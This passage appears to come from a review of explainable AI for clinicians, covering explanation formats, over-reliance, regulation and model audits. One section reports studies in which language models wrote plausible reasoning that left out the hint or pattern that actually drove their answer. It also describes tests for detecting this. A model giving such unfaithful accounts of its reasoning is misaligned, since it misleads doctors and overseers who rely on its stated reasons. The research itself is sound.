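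Participants ranked text alone, the riskiest format, first on average and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was about 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network made both sets of predictions.

### Doctors and the public in the skin study

Xu and colleagues found an even stronger effect among members of the public looking for melanoma. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw similar images, a heatmap, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images. With written reasons, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Both changes were larger than in any other group. Even text that dermatologists had rated as poor was persuasive. When the AI was right, such text led to accuracy 11.7 points higher than low-quality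 heatmaps did.

The same paper reaches a more optimistic conclusion about doctors. It describes 153 primary care physicians as "resilient" to wrong advice because the advice hardly changed their accuracy, with or without written reasons. But their accuracy had little room to fall. They had a much harder task, naming skin diseases from a photograph without a list to choose from, and before they saw the AI's answer, their own first answer was right only 11.5% of the time.

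Xu and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving medical students the same task, and found more "deferential" participants among the students. They counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases the AI got right. But a doctor who ignored the AI and could not identify the remaining conditions would also count as deferential. A better test would count how often doctors replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. For now, the X-ray study is the better guide to clinicians working outside their specialty, and it found that text misled them.

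The written reasons did not improve the physicians' accuracy either. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the reasons and by about 26 points with a prediction alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The reasons did seem to help the physicians judge whether their own answers were right. Their confidence was moderately correlated with being right when they had the reasons (r = 0.49), but almost uncorrelated without AI (r = 0.08).

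### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

The best result for written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought, in which the model sets out its reasoning step by step before its conclusion.

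| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (p = 0.15) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (p = 0.45) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on it.

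Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.04) and the list by 9.7 (p = 0.004). The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations (about 209 words versus 189), so the advantage over them was not due to length. Radiologists in all three groups rated the help about equally useful, so a survey of usefulness would not have revealed the difference.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but the table shows no such benefit over the single diagnosis, since radiologists in both groups followed wrong advice about 30% of the time. The step-by-step group did better partly because it followed correct advice more often and partly because it received more correct advice.

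The format of the answer changed GPT-4's accuracy as well as how the doctors read it. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One extra correct answer can raise the radiologists' average by up to 5 points, if none of them would have found it alone and all of them accept it. That could account for most of the 7.2-point advantage.

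Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the single diagnosis (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally correct, the advantage was no longer significant. The paper appears to report accuracy on those cases of 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis, compared with 78% for radiologists working alone. Having fewer cases makes a real difference harder to detect, and accuracy this high leaves little room for one. Even so, accuracy was slightly higher with the list than with the reasoning, which is a reason not to treat the 12.2 points as the effect of reading a chain of thought.

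The warning about lists should also be read with caution. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong on seven cases in the list format but on only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the rates for following wrong advice come from different cases. Still, a rate of 63–80% is striking. In three of the seven cases, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses, but that would not explain why they so often accepted the first entry.

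GPT-4 is now an old model; this experiment used a version from February 2024, and the radiologists used its answers in late 2025. Current models make fewer diagnostic mistakes and write better, so doctors would get wrong advice less often but might find it harder to recognise. The later publications do not show how current models would affect doctors, because Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V and Chu and colleagues used a simulated system with planned errors. Anyone choosing a format for a current model should repeat the comparison with that model and include enough of its real mistakes.

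### Why written reasoning may not be faithful

A written reason can be medically correct without being the model's reason. How likely this is depends on how the system produces the text:

| Study | What wrote the text | How the text relates to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rago and colleagues | A template with occlusion scores filled in | Each sentence gives a measured change in the prediction |
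| Kayser and colleagues | A text generator attached to the X-ray network | It wrote the text after the network had chosen the diagnosis |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4V | It explained the prediction of a separate network |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | It wrote its reasoning on the way to its own diagnosis |

Template-based explanations are the most limited and the most faithful. In the X-ray study, the network made its diagnosis before the text was generated, so the text could not have influenced it. The text generator had learned from radiologists' reports how people describe pneumonia, and it received "pneumonia" as part of its input. It would therefore have produced a suitable description even if the network had based its diagnosis on a label in the corner of the image.

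In the skin study, GPT-4V explained predictions that it had no part in making. For one harmless but unusual mole that the network had classified as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, so the sentence sounded like evidence. But GPT-4V was justifying an answer it had been given, and the network may have relied on something else.

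A chain of thought is different because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer. But the answer does not have to depend on it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

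Newer models that produce long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. These results show that a long, detailed chain of thought can still leave out something that influenced the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

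A hospital could easily create such a hint by accident. Suppose a language model reads an X-ray together with a referral letter that includes the words "probably pneumonia". The model diagnoses pneumonia and describes haze in the lower right lung. The doctor takes this as independent support for the referring colleague's opinion, although the model may have based its diagnosis on the letter. Developers can test for this by deleting the two words and running the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the written reasoning left out a cause. They can also insert a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step.

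Unfaithful reasoning may still help a doctor diagnose a patient. If the text mentions haze in the lower right lung, the doctor can look for it, and the finding counts as evidence whether or not the model used it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment could have benefited in this way without learning anything about GPT-4. But the doctor can't safely treat the text as a description of the model, for instance by assuming that the diagnosis must be wrong because the haze is absent.

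Having a language model write reports from feature scores is a partial solution, because a program can check each sentence against the scores. If a report on the invented ward patient gave a racing heart as a reason for the prediction, the program would catch the error before anyone read it, because heart rate had a score of 0. The checked report would be as faithful as the scores, but it would share their problems with baselines and correlated features.

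## Matching the explanation to the clinical decision

Since layout alone can change how quickly doctors work, the best explanation may depend on the task. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why studies comparing graphs with tables had conflicting results. She argued that people solve a problem by building a mental picture of it from the task and the display. If the task and display involve the same kind of information, people can use the display directly; otherwise they have to convert the information first, which takes time and causes mistakes.

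A table of lactate readings, for example, suits a nurse who needs the exact value at noon, while a line graph suits a doctor who wants to know whether lactate is rising. Vessey compared displays of the same data, but types of explanation also differ in content, so a poor match can leave the user without an answer. When the nurse in the earlier example recounts the breaths and gets 22 instead of 26, the rule shows that the alert still applies, but the feature scores don't, however clear the chart is.

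Researchers could test whether matching the explanation to the decision matters by giving clinicians two types of explanation for each of two tasks. If it matters, the type that helps more on one task should have a smaller advantage, or none, on the other. None of the comparisons among clinicians described above used this design, so the matches in the table rest mostly on reasoning about what each decision requires.

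| Decision | What the clinician must find out | What could supply it | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an image | Where the abnormality is, and what it is | Highlights for the location; concepts or contrasting cases for the diagnosis | Some for accurate locations, little for the rest |
| Answering a deterioration alert | Whether the alert is real, and what to check first | Feature scores, with a rule or counterfactual for doubtful readings | Clinicians' preferences only |
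| Choosing a treatment | What would happen under each option | None of the four types alone | Almost none |
| Auditing a model before use | How the model behaves across many patients | Global explanations or an interpretable model | Real faults found, but others missed |

### Reading an image

Radiologists must find an abnormality and then decide what it is. A highlight can help with the first step, especially when the abnormality is small. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, boxes had a large advantage over typical images for a broken rib and almost none for pneumonia. This is the closest thing to evidence of cognitive fit among clinicians, but experts drew those boxes, and heatmaps computed from real networks have not clearly helped more than the prediction alone.

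Highlighting part of an image is much less useful when the doctor already knows where to look, as with a mole in plain view. The doctor then needs to know which features distinguish one diagnosis from another. Concepts, counterfactual images or similar cases from both classes may help with this. The gains with PI-RADS features on inconclusive prostate lesions fit this reasoning, but that study had no group that saw only the prediction. The melanoma experiment compared predictions with and without dermatological concepts, and found that the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy.

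Diagnosis also has the most evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnosis. Of the 140, 53 included explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight of these reported better interpretability and accuracy, while 22 found that some styles increased mental effort or over-reliance. Those counts add up to more than 53, so some studies must have found both. The counts also combine heatmaps, similar cases and confidence scores, so they can't show which of these suits which diagnosis.

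### Answering a deterioration alert

A nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether it is genuine and what to examine first. Feature scores suit this task because they give a short list of readings to check. If a reading looks wrong, a rule or counterfactual can show whether correcting it would cancel the alert. The ward clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study preferred feature scores, but the study contained no false alarms and nobody had to act on an alert.

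The 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted more than a list of readings. Ten asked for data they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, and nine wanted the patient's history and other conditions. Trends matter because two patients can both be breathing 26 times a minute when one patient's rate has risen from 16 and the other's has fallen from 34. The invented model gives both patients the same score and explanation. A graph of past readings would show the difference without explaining the model, so a hospital could add one to any type of explanation.

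Explanations can also show change over time. In a 2026 survey, 206 clinicians compared three displays of SHAP scores for a model that uses ten measurements over seven hours to predict whether intensive care patients will soon need a breathing tube. They judged a heatmap of the scores over time more useful in practice than a bar chart or a force plot, which shows how scores push the prediction up or down. This supports Vessey's original idea about layout, but all three displays used feature scores, so the survey did not compare them with other types of explanation.

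### Choosing a treatment

To choose between treatments, a clinician needs to know what would happen to this patient under each one, but the four types of explanation describe why a model made its prediction. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of treatment failure with LIME scores. One participant said, "I need something to intervene on. I don't need a risk assessment".

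Some prescribers planned to use the feature scores to choose an intervention, which is the same mistake as reading a counterfactual as treatment advice. One imagined a patient whose risk was 20% due to drug use, 15% to missed medication and 15% to homelessness, and suggested asking social workers to find housing. The score doesn't show how much housing would help, though it may well be the right response. Housing could reduce the risk by more than the 15% attributed to homelessness if the patient also misses doses because there is nowhere to deliver them, or by less if homelessness merely tends to accompany some other problem.

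Similar past patients can also mislead doctors about which treatment to choose. Suppose five of the ten most similar patients received a strong antibiotic and five received a standard one. Three deteriorated on the strong drug and one on the standard drug. Doctors may have given the strong drug to patients who already looked worse, so these results don't show that it is harmful. A rule from a treatment guideline is safer because it can draw on randomized trials, which assign drugs by chance. However, the rule explains the guideline's advice, not a neural network's prediction.

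Requests for explanations may be easier to meet when the stakes are lower. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at a Danish online clinic used a model that suggests which of four treatment programmes suits a patient. They valued feature scores for and against each suggestion because these resembled their own reasoning, but they would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview.

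Evidence about effects on patients is scarce. Only 26 of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review concerned treatment or planning, and four of those measured patients' clinical outcomes. The review covers AI support in general, so those four do not isolate the effect of an explanation.

### Auditing a model before use

An auditor needs a global explanation, one that shows how a model behaves across many patients, including whether it relies on something it shouldn't. Explanations have exposed such faults. One revealed that the endoscopy network treated an insertion tube as a sign of health. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and found it had learned that asthma lowers the risk.

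The pattern was real because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied them that treatment. The model added up a separate, readable contribution from each feature, so doctors could see asthma's contribution and remove it.

Post-hoc methods are less dependable for this job. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image networks to rely on artefacts, then tested feature scores, concept activation vectors and methods that rank training examples. The explanations did little to help auditors detect an artefact they didn't already suspect, especially a hard-to-see one such as a blurred background. TCAV's failure to detect the insertion tube is consistent with this. An explanation that shows no artefact is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound,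 and one that suggests an artefact is a reason to change the image and run the model again.

Clinicians seem to distinguish auditing a model from treating a patient. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a copilot with a screen that plots how a measurement relates to predicted risk across a sample of patients. One obstetrician thought that engineers would use the screen for "model validation", and another thought it was mainly useful for research.

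### What clinicians ask for

People in different roles tend to want different things from an explanation. In the HIV study, prescribers were more sceptical of the AI than support staff were and cared more about which variables lay behind a score, while support staff cared more about how a prediction would help them coordinate care. But prescribers disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One wanted the weights to decide what to fix first, and another was "not so interested in the nitty gritty". The study included only four physicians and two nurse practitioners, so their views are examples of what prescribers may want and may not be typical.

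Clinicians' views on how seniority affects the need for explanations differ from their behaviour. Only two of the 14 people interviewed about alerts mentioned experience, and they suggested that junior staff need explanations more. Zhu and colleagues recorded how 12 clinicians used a system that predicts death within a year for dialysis patients or premature birth for pregnant women. Senior clinicians examined individual points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for junior clinicians (p < 0.001), and more often compared past trends with current values.

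Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians were challenging the AI, while juniors used it to organise their thinking. The seniors may also have found the display harder to read, since one chief physician spent a long time on charts she considered cluttered. Only three of the 12 participants were juniors. The paper also reports nine seniors in the full study of 16, but its participant list shows 11 who meet its definition of more than five years' experience.

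The same study shows why it is not enough for users to be satisfied. All 16 clinicians judged some past cases with the system and others from a plain summary of the record. With the system, their mental workload was lower (41.6 vs. 47.5 out of 100, p = 0.02) and their confidence was higher (3.7 vs. 3.3 out of 5, p = 0.02). The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians. It was 72.5% with the system and 62.5% with the summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The summary included no prediction, so none of these differences can be attributed to the explanations alone.

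Clinicians want less explanation when they are short of time. In the alert interviews, seven people asked for explanations that are simple, concise and optional, and five wanted to see the main point at a glance. Interviewees also expected to need explanations less as they got to know a system. This is reasonable if they have learned from feedback where the system fails. But if they have only become used to it, they may no longer be checking when a change in the patients or the software makes the model less accurate.

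Some clinicians would look at an explanation only when they disagree with the AI. An HIV clinician said so, and the neurosurgeons in an earlier study asked for heatmaps more often in such cases. This saves time but misses shared mistakes. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions, the clinician would be wrong in 20 and the AI in 12, with both wrong in six. They disagree in 20 cases, and the clinician opens the explanation in each. The clinician doesn't check the six cases in which both are wrong, because the two agree.

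When clinicians look at an explanation, they tend to judge it by whether it makes medical sense. One kidney specialist in Zhu and colleagues' study said that the AI's emphasis on sodium and a hormone she rarely considered "opened up my thinking". A chief physician lost trust when the written summary mentioned a digestive disease that was not in the record. His loss of trust was plainly justified. The specialist's reaction may have been useful too, but an explanation can be medically plausible without reflecting how the model produced its output.

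Clinicians in the alert interviews saw the same prediction with two explanations that ranked different causes first. Most did not mind the conflict, since they would examine the patient anyway, and six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But every prediction in the exercise was correct. Conflicting explanations might matter more with a false alarm, because a nurse could spend time investigating a cause that played no part in the alert.

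### Feature scores, examples or several types together

Researchers make different recommendations based on this evidence. Brown and colleagues recommend showing feature scores first, because clinicians rated them highest. Ratings are weak evidence of how explanations affect decisions, but the advice still seems sensible for an alert that mainly requires a quick check of the inputs.

Ud Din and colleagues favour example- and concept-based explanations, arguing that they encourage comparison and use familiar terms. The studies behind this advice are weak. The argument is strongest when the task is to name a finding in an image, where a highlight helps least.

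A third option is to show several types together, since each helps with a different question, but this can overwhelm users. Zhu and colleagues' system combined a risk curve, feature scores, written advice and the population screen. Clinicians rated these components as useful (80 out of 100 on average) but gave the whole system only 64 for usability, and several called the main chart messy or overwhelming. The researchers now suggest showing the overall trend and the three most important factors first, and the rest on request. This fits what clinicians ask for, but a layered display has a drawback if users open the second layer only when they already disagree with the system.

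### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who helped develop the rule lists described earlier. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that if a readable model performs as well as a black box, developers should use it rather than choose a type of post-hoc explanation for the black box.

Her central argument is that a perfectly faithful explanation would be an equally good model, so nobody would need the black box. A less faithful explanation is wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

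Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models have to be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her best-known example, a list of three rules using only age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use.

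One reply is that the argument works better for tables than for scans. Rudin's group helped develop ProtoPNet for images, but its similarity scores still come from an ordinary neural network. Another reply is that people can misuse even an interpretable model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted participants.

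Neither reply justifies using a black box where an interpretable model does equally well. Rudin suggests that anyone who sells a black box for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. Hospitals could already ask for this comparison from vendors of deterioration models based on vital signs and blood tests.

### Ghassemi and colleagues' case for validation

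Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that explaining individual predictions can make AI safe. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they argue that a heatmap marks only a location, so doctors assume that the network detected what a doctor would have seen there. The explanation itself can also be wrong, and the doctor has no way to tell whether it is reliable for a particular patient.

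They would rather have hospitals test models thoroughly, on patients from different places and groups and ideally in randomised trials. They compare AI to medicines such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials show it works, although nobody fully understands how. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults and understand a model's general behaviour, which is the auditing task described above.

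When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the software company Epic's widely used sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan in 2021, they found that it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Explanations of individual alerts could not have revealed the missed cases, because such explanations cover only patients who set off an alert.

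The comparison with medicines has limits. A tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, and its developers may update it. Good average results also don't help a nurse who suspects that somebody has mistyped a respiratory rate. The nurse needs to see the readings the model used, which are easier to provide than a faithful account of how it combined them.

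Clinicians want evidence from testing. Nine of the 14 people in the alert interviews linked their trust to evidence or proven clinical benefit, and the Danish psychologists asked for continuing evaluation results. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore have good reason to make validation the first requirement. Rudin's proposal is compatible with theirs, since a hospital can validate a readable model as thoroughly as any other.

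### What the FDA guidance requires

In the United States, explanations help determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) interprets a law that exempts software that meets four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

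To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the following in plain language:

- the intended users, patients and purpose
- the inputs and the quality of data they require
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and on which patients
- relevant facts about the current patient, including missing or unexpected data

Much of this list concerns validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues would want, and none of it names a type of explanation. But the FDA mentions ways to show how the logic applied to a patient. One is to match the patient to criteria in a guideline, which resembles a rule-based explanation. Another is to compare the patient with a reference database, which resembles an example-based explanation. Developers may use other approaches.

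Software for two of the decisions discussed above falls outside the exemption, however good its explanations are. Software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and are more likely to over-rely on it. One of the FDA's examples of software it would regulate is a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. The FDA would probably also regulate a ward model that predicts deterioration over the same period.

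### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for the organisations that use high-risk systems, the staff who oversee them and the people affected by them. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for organisations such as hospitals to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Neither article specifies a type of explanation.

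Neither applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, with dates that depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

| Provision | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
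| Article 86 | Most uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, confirms that medical devices belong to the later group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 gives rights to the person affected by a decision, not to the clinician. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 regulation did not change this article. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter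 Into Force*, another law firm summary, notes that obligations the regulation does not address keep their original dates. But the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 also leaves out much of medicine, because it does not cover software that is high-risk only as a medical device. A patient whose cancer went undetected because a radiologist followed such software's reading of a mammogram could not use Article 86, although someone refused a loan on the basis of an AI credit score could ask the lender for an explanation. Article 86 does not specify a type of explanation, so the lender could presumably choose between feature scores, a rule and a counterfactual, as long as the result is clear and covers the main elements of the decision.
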